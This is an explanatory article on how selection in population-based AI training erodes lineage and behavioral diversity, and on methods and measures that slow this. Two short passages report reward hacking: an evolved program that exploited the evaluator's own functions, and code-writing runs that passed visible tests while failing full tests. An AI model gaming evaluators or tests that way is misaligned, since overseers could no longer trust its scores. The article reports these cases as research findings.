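# Preserving behavioral diversity under selection pressure in population-based AI training

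## Background: populations, selection and behavior

Population-based training is a family of methods for training, or searching over, many AI systems at once. These systems form the population, and they can be game-playing agents, robot controllers, computer programs or language models. Developers score the members, copy the ones that do well, drop the ones that do badly and repeat the process. Scores usually rise, but the population also tends to narrow. After enough rounds, every member may descend from one early ancestor, or the members may all act in much the same way. Preserving behavioral diversity means keeping members that act differently from one another, even though selection by score works against this.

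Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and in current systems the rule is nearly always a neural network. Language models undergo reinforcement learning during post-training, which follows their initial training on a huge body of text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows a typical recipe through its stages: fine-tuning on example answers, then optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with a reward from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

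### Score, select, copy, vary

A developer might train twenty simulated walking robots in rounds. In each round, the developer measures how far each robot gets in a minute, keeps the five that got farthest, and replaces the other fifteen with slightly altered copies of those five. Almost every method in this field is some version of this loop.

Fitness is the score used to compare members, here the distance walked. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in fitness affect which members are copied and which are removed. Keeping only one robot out of twenty is strong pressure, while removing only the worst robot each round is weak pressure. Mutation is a random change to one copy, such as a nudge to some of its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Crossover builds a new member from parts of two parents. It adds little in a uniform population, because crossing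 two very similar solutions gives a child close to both, which mutation alone could have produced (Sudholt, 2018, *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*).

A lineage consists of all members that descend by copying from one ancestor. With crossover, a member can belong to several lineages. A niche is a region of behavior, or of the space of possible solutions, whose occupants compete mainly with each other. The plain loop makes no such divisions, so a robot that hops competes with every robot that walks. If the hopping robot is slightly slower, the loop removes it, even if it is the last one that hops.

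### Where the loop runs

In population-based training, neural networks learn in the ordinary way between rounds of selection. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer normally fixes in advance. In one version, an agent in the bottom 20% of the population copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random agent from the top 20%, multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, using eight learners that start from the same base model. On a set of logic puzzles with well-tuned initial settings, the population averaged 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs. With poor initial settings,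 the averages were 76.4% and 40.9%. They note that replacing a language model's weights too often reduces diversity, so their rule copies weights only when the gap in fitness is large. When the gap is smaller, the rule changes only the hyperparameters.

In evolutionary search, the members of the population don't learn between rounds, so all improvement has to come from variation. The members may be strings of bits, the parameters of a controller, or programs. When they are programs, a language model can do the mutation by writing altered versions, which an evaluator then runs and scores. The score is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and the search may find programs that score well without doing what the developer wants. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) gives an example from a cloud-scheduling task, in which genuine programs scored no higher than about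 0.01. Others scored above 0.015, and inspection showed why. One of them searched the running process for the evaluator's own functions so that it could test candidate answers on them and submit the best. The researchers filtered out such programs with a hand-set threshold, without which the search would have copied them.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. A familiar example is a chess program that improves by playing against itself. The same policy scores well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones, so its fitness is relative and changes with the population. The simplest form of self-play has one learner, opponents drawn only from that learner's lineage, and no selection between agents. Larger systems maintain a pool of past versions or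 several learners at once, and choosing which ones to keep and play against is a form of selection.

### Genotype and behavior

In evolutionary computation, the genotype is what the loop copies, such as weights, code, a prompt or a string of bits. Behavior is what a member does when run. The size of a change in genotype does not determine the size of the change in behavior. Renaming every variable in a program changes the genotype throughout but leaves the behavior the same, whereas flipping one comparison sign can reverse what the program does.

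Behavior is also separate from fitness. Two robots may cover the same distance, one by hopping and the other by walking. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) treats behavior as whatever variables interest the user, such as a robot's final position in a maze or the share of time each foot touches the ground. How to choose and measure these variables is a separate subject.

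The distinction matters for premature convergence, the oldest name for the trouble with selection. Sudholt defines it as the collapse of a population onto copies of one genotype, or onto a set of very similar ones, before the search has properly explored the alternatives. His main example is a toy problem called TwoMax. Members are strings of *n* bits, and fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger:

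f(x) = max(number of ones in x, number of zeros in x)

The two best solutions are all ones and all zeros, which differ in every bit. The algorithm picks a parent at random and flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and the child replaces the worst member if it scores at least as well. Although this selection is gentle, the members usually all end up on one peak before any reaches the other, unless the population is large relative to *n*. The population can then reach the other peak only if a single mutation flips all *n* bits, which has probability n⁻ⁿ, or about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴ for strings of 30 bits.

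Forbidding duplicates does not stop the population from converging on one peak, because it then fills up with strings that differ by a single bit from the string at that peak. Diversity would look perfect if measured by counting distinct genotypes, even though all of them are on the same peak.

Population-based training of neural networks has the same weakness. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) traces it to selecting too often on short-term performance. The weights settle around one local solution, and the hyperparameters settle on values that improve performance quickly but may do worse later.

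### Two kinds of collapse

Lineage collapse means that every member of a population descends from one early ancestor. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their populations and found that all the final agents in each descended from a single initial agent, although several rival branches had survived for a long time. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for evolving prompts, defines its set of surviving prompts as collapsed if every pair shares an ancestor other than the original seed. The seed is excluded because every prompt descends from it, just as all eight of Xu and colleagues' learners descend from one base model. *SPLICE* also notes that checking parents is not enough to establish that there are two lineages, because two members with different parents may still share a grandparent.

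Behavioral collapse is the state in which members act alike, whatever their ancestry. Neither kind of collapse implies the other.

Models descended from a single ancestor can diverge again in behavior. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The hundred models were nearly identical on the standard test, with accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Standard test accuracy, the usual fitness score, would not have revealed this difference.

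Agents that never exchange anything can also end up with the same habit. *PopGen* (2026) includes a small game in which two partners must meet at one of four landmarks. The study trained four policies by self-play from separate random starts, and ran this experiment five times. Each policy committed to one landmark, and in one experiment all four chose the western one. On average, a set of four policies covered 2.8 landmarks, so it was less varied than its size suggests. Chance alone produces a good deal of overlap when four policies each settle on one of four landmarks, so the result doesn't require any other explanation.

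Members of a population sometimes share a habit because the reward encourages it. In the code-writing experiments of *hacktrace* (2026), ten runs used different random seeds and had no penalty for gaming the tests. No run copied another, and nobody selected among them. By the end, seven runs passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time and the full tests less than 2% of the time. Two others stopped solving anything, and one did not game the tests.

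The best-known case comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different commercial language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined that claim by asking 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, although no selection loop runs across the three companies. Schaeffer and colleagues are still skeptical of the broader thesis, with some reason. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, the remaining answers included many rarer images, and neither they nor the original researchers had asked people the same question. Most people might say "river" too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did compare models with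 people, on its own set of questions, and found most pairs of models more alike than pairs of people. The resemblance therefore seems real, but smaller than the first reports suggested.

Lineage collapse requires copying, but behavioral collapse can happen without it. Neither strictly requires differences in fitness, because when each generation is a finite sample of the one before, rare variants can disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in small villages. Biologists call this drift, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the idea to AI models.

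A single model's answers can also become less varied, which is different from a population losing diversity. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of one model and estimated that the number of effectively distinct answers fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, saw something similar when they asked for random numbers. Before post-training, different wordings of the request brought out different favorites, but after the first round of fine-tuning the wording hardly mattered. A population of such models could still be diverse if each had settled on something different.

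### Why people want diversity

People ask for diverse populations for four quite different reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

One reason to preserve diversity is to find better solutions. A search that only maximizes the score can get stuck on a local optimum, a solution better than all its near neighbors but not the best available. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) compared such a search with one over the same space of policies that also kept an archive of policies that behaved differently, and the search with the archive reached a higher top score. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for some problems. But diversity doesn't always help much. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a method for evolving coding agents whose best agents, in all three runs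 on one benchmark, came from a lineage already in place by the second generation. The method scored at least 96.7% by then, so there was little left to improve.

Another reason to preserve diversity is to withstand change. A robot with several gaits can switch to one that spares a broken leg, and a player with several strategies is harder to beat than a player with one. A higher top score in a simulator with an undamaged robot doesn't measure how well the robot copes with a broken leg, so researchers have to test it with the leg damaged.

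Diversity can also be the goal itself, because it gives people a choice. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) gives the example of portraits that all resemble the sitter but differ in palette, brushwork and degree of abstraction. This variety need not improve anything else, as long as the options are good and differ in ways the chooser cares about.

The last reason, and the one closest to AI safety, is to see what training can produce. A developer who trains one model sees only one of many possible outcomes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, with the same data and settings, though some of the gap may come from randomness in generating the answers. Ordinary measurements may not reveal such differences in advance. *Pretraining Representation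 Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) followed 278 pretraining runs and found that, at every checkpoint, performance on held-out data failed to distinguish the runs that would generalize well after fine-tuning from those that would not.

A badly behaved member of a population is useful in testing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses diversity methods to find failures that differ from one another. People shipping a product may instead want consistent behavior. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats differences between runs as a defect to remove, because users could notice when a routine update changes a model's tone or safety.

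## How copying the best agents leaves one lineage, and how to slow it

In population-based training (PBT), every member of the population runs the same short loop. Jaderberg and colleagues break it into five operations:

1. *Step*: the member makes ordinary gradient updates to its weights, using its own hyperparameters.
2. *Evaluate*: the program measures the member's fitness. This can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates improve. A translation model, for instance, can learn by predicting words while the developer ranks it by translation quality.
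3. *Ready*: the program checks whether the member has trained long enough since its last change. For game-playing agents this meant 1 million to 10 million steps.
4. *Exploit*: if the member is ready, a rule compares its fitness with the others' and may overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
5. *Explore*: if copying took place, the program alters the copied hyperparameters, and training resumes.

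Each member trains asynchronously, reading the others' latest scores and weights from shared storage. At the end, the developer keeps the member with the highest score.

The exploit rule sets the selection pressure. The usual choice is truncation, the bottom-copies-top rule described earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, in which an agent picks one rival at random and copies it only if the rival is better according to a statistical test on the last ten episodes.

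"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" compares PBT with random search, in which the same number of agents train with randomly chosen, fixed hyperparameters and never copy each other. With 40 agents on fifteen 3D navigation and memory tasks, the best agent's average score was 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with PBT. With 80 agents on four Atari games, it was 147% with random search and 181% with PBT. Part of the gain comes from better hyperparameters and part from luck, because an agent that happens to find a reward early gets copied, which benefits the whole population.

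Copying also explains why each of the two family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew leads back to a single initial agent. A member copies exactly one other member, and a lineage that dies out can't return, so the number of initial agents with living descendants can only fall. The researchers took the long survival of rival branches as a sign that PBT had considered several promising solutions before it settled on one.

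### Takeover by merit and by chance

An example with 32 agents shows how fast the founders' lineages disappear. After each round of training, a copy of each of the top 8 replaces one of the bottom 8, and the middle 16 are neither copied nor replaced.

Suppose one agent has an advantage that all its copies inherit, so its lineage always occupies the top ranks. The lineage grows from 1 agent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32. It doubles each round while all its members fit into the top 8, then gains eight members a round, and makes up the whole population after six rounds. No lineage can take over faster under this rule. A lineage with only a slight advantage would take longer, because noise in training and changes to the hyperparameters reshuffle the ranks.

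Now suppose instead that no agent is better than any other, and that the ranking is a fresh random shuffle every time. The 32 agents form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and after each round exactly 8 of those pairs consist of a winner and its new copy. Two agents picked at random therefore share a parent in the previous round with probability 8/496 = 1/62, and on average their nearest common ancestor lies 62 rounds back. For the whole population, a standard approximation from population genetics adds up the waits as 32 lines of descent merge into one:

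62 × 2 × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 120 rounds

Chance alone therefore produces lineage collapse, but about twenty times more slowly than a decisive advantage does. The figure assumes a constant population, independent shuffles, one clone per winner and no crossover. It also treats the lines as merging one at a time, which slightly overstates the wait. Collapse is faster under ordinary truncation because several losers may copy the same winner. If each of the 8 losers copies one of the 8 winners at random, the probability of a shared parent rises to about 1/43 and the wait drops to a little over 80 rounds.

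Given this arithmetic, the single surviving founder in a family tree may have been no better than the rest. Long-lived rival branches also don't show that the search was comparing promising alternatives. The last two lines take just over half of the 120 rounds to merge, so a population ranked by coin flips would usually have long-lived rivals too.

### Two ways for the score to suffer

A single lineage does not harm the score if its founder was on the way to the best solution. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* names the two harmful effects of frequent selection mentioned earlier.

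Diversity collapse happens when agents gather around one local optimum, and hyperparameter collapse happens when hyperparameters settle on values that help only in the short term. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Lowering it tends to raise the score at once, because the agent settles into the solution it is already near. Selection therefore favors agents with low rates, and the next round favors even lower ones. Agents that kept a high rate score worse and are replaced by copies that inherit the low rate and can't move far enough to find a different solution before the next comparison.

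The researchers tested this in Brax, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. They trained 32 agents and, every million steps, replaced the bottom quarter with clones of the top quarter. PBT tuned the learning rate and a setting that encourages random exploration. Their own method, MF-PBT, splits the population into groups that select at different intervals. The scores below are for the best of the 32 agents, averaged over the middle half of seven random seeds.

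| Task | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M | MF-PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9021 | 8348 | 9266 | 17713 | 16171 | 23793 |
| Hopper | 2437 | 2542 | 2579 | 2498 | 2519 | 2819 |
| Ant | 6858 | 6820 | 7115 | 9050 | 7900 | 9654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4906 | 4914 | 5154 | 5503 | 5143 | 5837 |
| Walker2D | 3309 | 3822 | 3852 | 7005 | 3870 | 9545 |

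PBT looked fine at 50 million steps, but by a billion it trailed random search on four of the five tasks, all except Hopper. On Walker2D it gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. A single agent with the simulator's default settings reached 4261 on that task, more than PBT achieved with 32 agents copying from each other. A PBT variant that chooses new hyperparameters with a statistical model, instead of at random, also fell behind random search in the long run.

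These runs mix the two kinds of collapse. To isolate the effect of cloning, the researchers fixed every agent's hyperparameters at the defaults, so that selection copied only weights, and compared the result with 32 independent runs at the same settings. PBT still fell behind the independent runs in some cases, which hyperparameter collapse can't explain. But on HalfCheetah and Walker2D it beat them, presumably by spreading lucky discoveries, and its score dropped when the researchers turned hyperparameter tuning back on.

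Walker2D has the most dramatic numbers in the table, but it is poor evidence against cloning because most of the damage there looks like hyperparameter collapse. The evidence for diversity collapse comes from the other tasks, and it is indirect. The researchers inferred the collapse from scores and didn't count surviving lineages or measure how differently the agents moved.

### Adding more agents

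The obvious response to losing lineages is to use a larger population, and very small populations do seem to perform worse. On the Atari game Amidar, Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT scored lower than random search with 10 agents (1511 against 1742) but much higher with 80 (3018 against 2055). They recommend using at least 20 agents.

In the 32-agent example, though, enlarging the population delays collapse by chance much more than it delays takeover by a higher-scoring lineage. With 64 agents and 16 clones per round, collapse by pure chance takes about 248 rounds instead of 120, while a dominant lineage takes over in seven rounds instead of six.

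The Brax experiments fit this. Raising PBT from 32 to 80 agents helped a lot on Hopper, but PBT still did poorly on Walker2D. On Humanoid, 64 agents did worse than 32. The researchers suspect that a large population finds a high-scoring local optimum sooner, and then the whole population converges on it. Every added agent also requires a full training run.

What happens as the population grows without limit? Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, worked this out for an idealized version of PBT in which weights train quickly and hyperparameters change slowly, through copying and mutation. If training between selections lasts long enough, the weights *θ* settle into a stable distribution μ(*θ*|*h*) for each hyperparameter setting *h*. Selection then acts on an averaged fitness instead of the score of any one network:

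F̄(*h*) = log ∫ exp(F(*θ*, *h*)) μ(*θ*|*h*) d*θ*

Their main convergence theorem assumes that F̄ has a single best setting *h*\*, that the initial population extends to it, and that F̄ satisfies some conditions on its shape. With strong enough selection, the population's mean setting *m*(*t*) then obeys

|*m*(*t*) − *h*\*|² ≤ e^(−*t*) |*m*(0) − *h*\*|² + (1 − e^(−*t*)) · tol/2

where tol is any tolerance chosen in advance and one unit of time is one expected copying event per agent. For someone tuning hyperparameters this is good news, because the population heads for the best setting exponentially fast. For someone hoping to keep a variety of settings it means that numbers alone won't do it. Mutation still spreads the agents around the winner, and stronger mutation spreads them more widely.

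The theorem doesn't cover problems with several equally good solutions, but one of the paper's simulations does. It ran 100,000 agents on the Himmelblau function, a test problem with four equally good optima, and the population ended up concentrated around one of them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to exp(100 × fitness), so a fitness lead of 0.1 made it about 22,000 times as likely to be copied. Under that much selection pressure, small early differences between agents can decide which optimum the population ends up around.

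Borghi and colleagues leave finite populations to future work. This is a large omission for anyone running 8 or 32 agents, because losses by chance vanish in the infinite-population limit they study.

### Selecting less often

Lineages disappear in selection rounds, so a developer can slow the loss by selecting less often. In a billion-step run, selecting every million steps gives 1,000 rounds, and selecting every 50 million gives 20. In the 32-agent example, the longer interval raises the minimum time for a takeover from 6 million steps to 300 million. Collapse by chance would take about 6 billion steps, six times the length of the run. Longer intervals also weaken hyperparameter collapse, because the benefits of a high learning rate have time to appear before agents are compared.

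*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* includes PBT runs with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Most of the runs with longer intervals beat random search, which has no selection. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah.

Copying less often makes training less efficient, because poor agents keep using computation until the next round and the hyperparameters can adapt only coarsely to the needs of training. The developer also has to find the right interval, which may take several full runs. Replacing a smaller share of the population each round should slow the loss of diversity in much the same way. The researchers mention that option but did not test it.

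### Sub-populations and migration

An island model divides the population into groups that select among their own members and exchange members only occasionally. Researchers in evolutionary computation have used island models for decades, and some systems that search for programs using language models also have them.

If the same 32 agents are split into four islands of eight, and each island copies its best two agents over its worst two, a dominant lineage fills its island in four rounds (growing from 1 agent to 2, 4, 6, then 8). By chance alone, one lineage takes over in about 25 rounds. Each island therefore collapses to a single lineage faster than the undivided population would. But if the islands never exchange agents, each keeps at least one lineage of its own, so at least four survive the whole run. These lineages may still behave alike, because separate islands can arrive at the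 same solution.

When islands are completely isolated, each has to make every discovery for itself, and a stuck island keeps wasting its share of the computation. Migration fixes this but no longer guarantees that the islands keep separate lineages. The more often members move, the more the islands act like one population.

MF-PBT is an island model with a different selection interval for each island. Its four groups of eight select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When a group's turn comes, the program ranks its members in pairs:

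- The top two serve as parents.
- The next two continue unchanged.
- The third pair is open to migration. If the best agents from other groups score higher, they replace them.
- The bottom two become altered clones of the parents.

An agent that migrates from a slower group keeps both its weights and its hyperparameters. If it is ahead of the fast group's agents, the fast group has probably been selecting for short-term gains, and replacing both weights and hyperparameters lets it start over. An agent that migrates from a faster group keeps only its weights and takes its hyperparameters from the best agent of the group it joins. Its score may well be real, but its learning rate has probably collapsed, and this rule keeps that rate from spreading.

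Migration between groups and the option to copy weights without their hyperparameters both seem to matter. MF-PBT did better than four groups with no migration, and better than a version in which hyperparameters always moved with the weights. In the history of one successful Humanoid agent, fast and slow groups alternated in changing the learning rate. Fast groups raised it briefly and then lowered it, slow groups lowered it gradually over a long stretch, and fast groups finished by lowering it steeply.

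The same history shows why the method is limited in preserving lineages. That agent's ancestry ran through groups of every speed. Weights can migrate in both directions, so one founder's descendants can still end up in every group. The asymmetry protects only the slow groups' *hyperparameters*. MF-PBT delays the loss of diversity long enough to improve the score, as its designers intended, but it does not guarantee how many kinds of agent remain.

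It needs no more agents than PBT does, but it requires more choices. Spacing the intervals more evenly, at 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps, helped slightly on Hopper and Walker2D but hurt badly on Humanoid.

The researchers also tried an existing variant of PBT that stores the 16 best agents seen so far and returns them to the population every 50 rounds. This helped on Hopper, where PBT's performance sometimes crashed and an old copy could restore it. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all belonged to the same local optimum. A store ranked by score alone can fill up with near-duplicates, just as the population can.

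### Rewarding fast improvement

Long intervals give agents time to show their long-term prospects. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, tried to predict those prospects instead. Their method, FIRE PBT, assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up performing better.

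FIRE PBT also uses sub-populations, but arranges them in a chain. The last group selects greedily on the current score, as in ordinary PBT. Every earlier group selects for weights that would improve quickly under the next group's hyperparameters. To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator trains a copy of the weights of an agent in the earlier group, using the hyperparameters of the best agent in the next group. The program compares the evaluators' learning curves over stretches that start from similar scores, so a network gains no advantage from starting at a higher score. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the agent whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that agent copies the evaluator's weights.

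An early group can therefore keep a high learning rate that hurts its current scores, as long as its weights do well once the rate comes down. Dalibard and Jaderberg tested this on ImageNet with 50 workers, tuning only the learning rate. They then trained a new network on each schedule the methods had found. PBT's schedules gave 71.7% accuracy on average and FIRE PBT's gave 76.5%. A random search around a schedule hand-tuned by experts gave 76.6%. With only 22 workers, FIRE PBT still reached 76.0%.

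That is strong evidence that greedy tuning held PBT back on this task. It provides little evidence about behavioral diversity, which the experiment wasn't designed to preserve. Each group converges on a narrow range of hyperparameters, and the final network's weights have passed from one group to the next.

FIRE PBT needs extra compute for its evaluators, which took up 18 of the 50 workers on ImageNet. The developer must also choose the number of groups and the length of the trials. The method's central assumption can fail, for example when a network improves quickly but levels off at low performance. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* calls it a strong assumption but doesn't compare its own method with FIRE PBT directly, because FIRE PBT has no public code and repeating the ImageNet experiment would have taken too many resources.

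### Replacing only past a gap

Truncation always overwrites the lowest-ranked agents, even when only noise separates them from the rest. If 32 agents are equally good, it still overwrites eight of them. Xu and colleagues avoid some of this with their gap rule for language models.

Their rule applies only to the bottom quarter of learners, which is two out of eight. It replaces one of these if it trails the best learner by more than the standard deviation of the scores or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger. It changes only the hyperparameters if the gap is smaller than that but still exceeds a tenth of the standard deviation or 2% of the best score, whichever is larger. Suppose the best learner solves 80% of the validation problems and the standard deviation is 3 points. A learner in the bottom quarter would get new weights if it solved 75%, only new hyperparameters if it solved 77%,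 and no changes if it solved 79%.

A learner with large batches may take far longer per update than its peers, so the program compares learners after they have run for the same amount of time. A learner that receives new weights must train for at least 40 more minutes before the rule can apply to it again.

The linked and independent learners had the same resources, four GPUs each. Each group used 2,112 GPU-hours on the logic puzzles and two other benchmarks, and 2,880 on a fourth, longer benchmark. The table adds the best and worst learners, meaning those with the highest and lowest validation scores, to the puzzle averages given earlier. All figures in the table cover the last fifth of training.

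| Starting settings | Training | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Well tuned | Population | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Independent | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Population | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

With good settings, the gap between the best and worst learners shrank from 5.0 points to 1.1, and with poor settings it shrank from 19.2 to 1.0. But with good settings, a developer who ships only the best model would gain almost nothing. Results for the best learner were mixed on other tasks. On a blend of math, science and coding problems, its score rose from 56.8% to 62.0%. AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks that agents complete by writing code. On its harder test set, the linked learners were better on average, but the best independent learner beat the best linked one, 68.4% to 64.2%.

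Copying accounted for much of the improvement. With poor settings, a version that copied weights without mutating hyperparameters still averaged 70.1% on the puzzles. On the math, science and coding blend, the full method averaged 60.6%, a version that mutated hyperparameters without copying averaged 52.2%, and independent training averaged 49.3%.

Xu and colleagues intended the gap rule to preserve diversity, but they didn't compare it with ordinary truncation or report how many lineages survived. They report 82 replacements in the eight-learner puzzle run. If donors and recipients were random, the arithmetic used above would predict a single lineage after about 49. Taking donors from the top and recipients from the bottom speeds up collapse, while the option of restoring an old checkpoint, sometimes the learner's own, slows it down. Still, the whole population probably descended from one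 of its eight original learners well before the run ended. A gap rule prevents needless replacements among near-equals but does little to stop a lineage that is clearly ahead. It also gives the developer two more thresholds to set and requires letting mediocre learners keep running.

The study also doesn't measure behavioral diversity. It tracks the spread of hyperparameters and finds that both available training objectives stayed in use throughout. It also tracks answer length and token entropy (how unpredictable a model's next word is), but these describe each model separately. None of the measurements compares how different learners tackle the same problem. The narrow range of scores doesn't show whether the learners behaved alike, since McCoy, Min and Linzen's hundred BERT models also had nearly identical scores and still behaved very differently.

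## Defining behavior and measuring diversity

Before measuring how differently agents behave, a developer has to decide which differences count. Two walking robots may differ in how they move their legs, where they end up, how much energy they use, or how they react to a shove. A population can vary a lot in one respect and hardly at all in the others. The developer makes the choice explicit with a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers or labels that describes how an agent behaves, apart from how well it scores.

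### Descriptors written by hand

*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) gives two descriptors that researchers have used with the same six-legged robot. The first is the share of time each leg touches the ground. Searching for variety in these six numbers, with speed as the fitness, produces many fast gaits, which is useful if a leg breaks. The second is the robot's position after three seconds of walking. Searching for variety in position produces ways to walk in different directions, which a navigation program needs.

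Hand-written descriptors take little compute and are easy to interpret, but the developer has to know in advance which differences matter. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) uses a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck around a table. If the descriptor is the puck's final position, a direct shot into a corner and one that bounces in off a wall count as the same behavior.

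### Descriptors learned from recordings

The same paper presents AURORA, a quality-diversity (QD) algorithm that learns its descriptor from what the robots' sensors record. QD algorithms search for many solutions that are both good and behaviorally different, and keep them in an archive. During AURORA's search, a neural network called an encoder compresses each agent's recording, such as a camera image of 12,288 numbers, into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. From time to time, AURORA retrains the encoder on the recordings of every agent in the archive and recalculates their descriptors. It does this often at first, when new behaviors appear frequently, and less often later.

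On three simulated tasks, AURORA did about as well as searches with hand-written descriptors, and the solutions in its archives varied in more ways. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found that AURORA performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites, the standard QD algorithm, did with a hand-written descriptor.

An encoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the recording, which may not be what the developer cares about. If the camera takes a picture only at the end of the run, no encoder can recover the route. Grillotti and Cully (2022) add that AURORA is designed to cover everything a robot can do, so irrelevant behaviors take up space in its limited archive.

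Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a fuller description of behavior, the occupancy measure. This is how often a policy reaches each state *s* and takes each action *a* there, with later steps counting slightly less:

ρ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = *s*, Aₜ = *a*)

P is the probability of that state and action at step *t*, and γ is 0.999. Under standard assumptions, different policies have different occupancy measures, so in principle this description loses nothing. It is far too large to use directly, though, and AutoQD reduces it in four steps:

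1. The program runs the policy five times and records every state and action.
2. It feeds each state-action pair through 100 randomly chosen cosine functions and averages the results, which gives 100 numbers per policy. The distance between two policies' lists approximates a standard distance between their occupancy measures. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the numbers of runs and functions grow.
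3. It finds the four directions in which the policies in the archive vary most, giving better policies more weight. A policy's position along these directions is its descriptor.
4. A QD algorithm called CMA-MAE searches for good policies with new descriptors. The program recalculates the four directions five times during the 500 iterations.

AutoQD can still miss differences in behavior. The four numbers reflect how the policies found so far differ, so behaviors the search hasn't yet discovered don't affect them. The occupancy measure also covers only situations that arise in the training environment.

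### Labels from a language-model judge

Language models have no physical movements to measure, so a developer can instead ask another language model to read each transcript and assign a label, such as "solved the task", "asked for help" or "altered the tests". This model can apply distinctions that would be hard to write as a formula. But it can't label behavior that the transcript omits, and a fixed list of labels, like any hand-written descriptor, can miss differences its author didn't anticipate.

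Judges also make mistakes. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that when language models rate the diversity of texts, the results depend on the quality of their judgments and on the prompt. Even a small error rate can make identical agents look diverse. Suppose 100 agents all behave the same way, and a judge labels each with one of five behaviors, choosing a random wrong label 5% of the time. Each wrong label then has a 72% chance of appearing at least once, so on average the population appears to show 3.9 behaviors instead of one.

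### Five measures and their blind spots

Counting surviving lineages, meaning founders that still have descendants, requires no descriptor, only a record of which agent copied which. The count treats a lineage of one agent like a lineage of thirty, so it helps to calculate an effective number as well. If *pᵢ* is the share of the population descended from founder *i*, the effective number is exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*). If 29 of 32 agents descend from one founder and the other three each descend from a founder of their own, the count is 4, but the effective number is about 1.5. Both figures measure ancestry and give no information about how the agents behave.

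Mean pairwise distance is the average difference between two members of a population. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put all their agents in the same situations, measure how much each pair's action probabilities differ, and average over pairs and situations. This measures behavior directly, but the average can be high even when some agents are clones. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, two pairs of clones at 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean distance of 0.67, while four different agents spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean distance of only 0.56.

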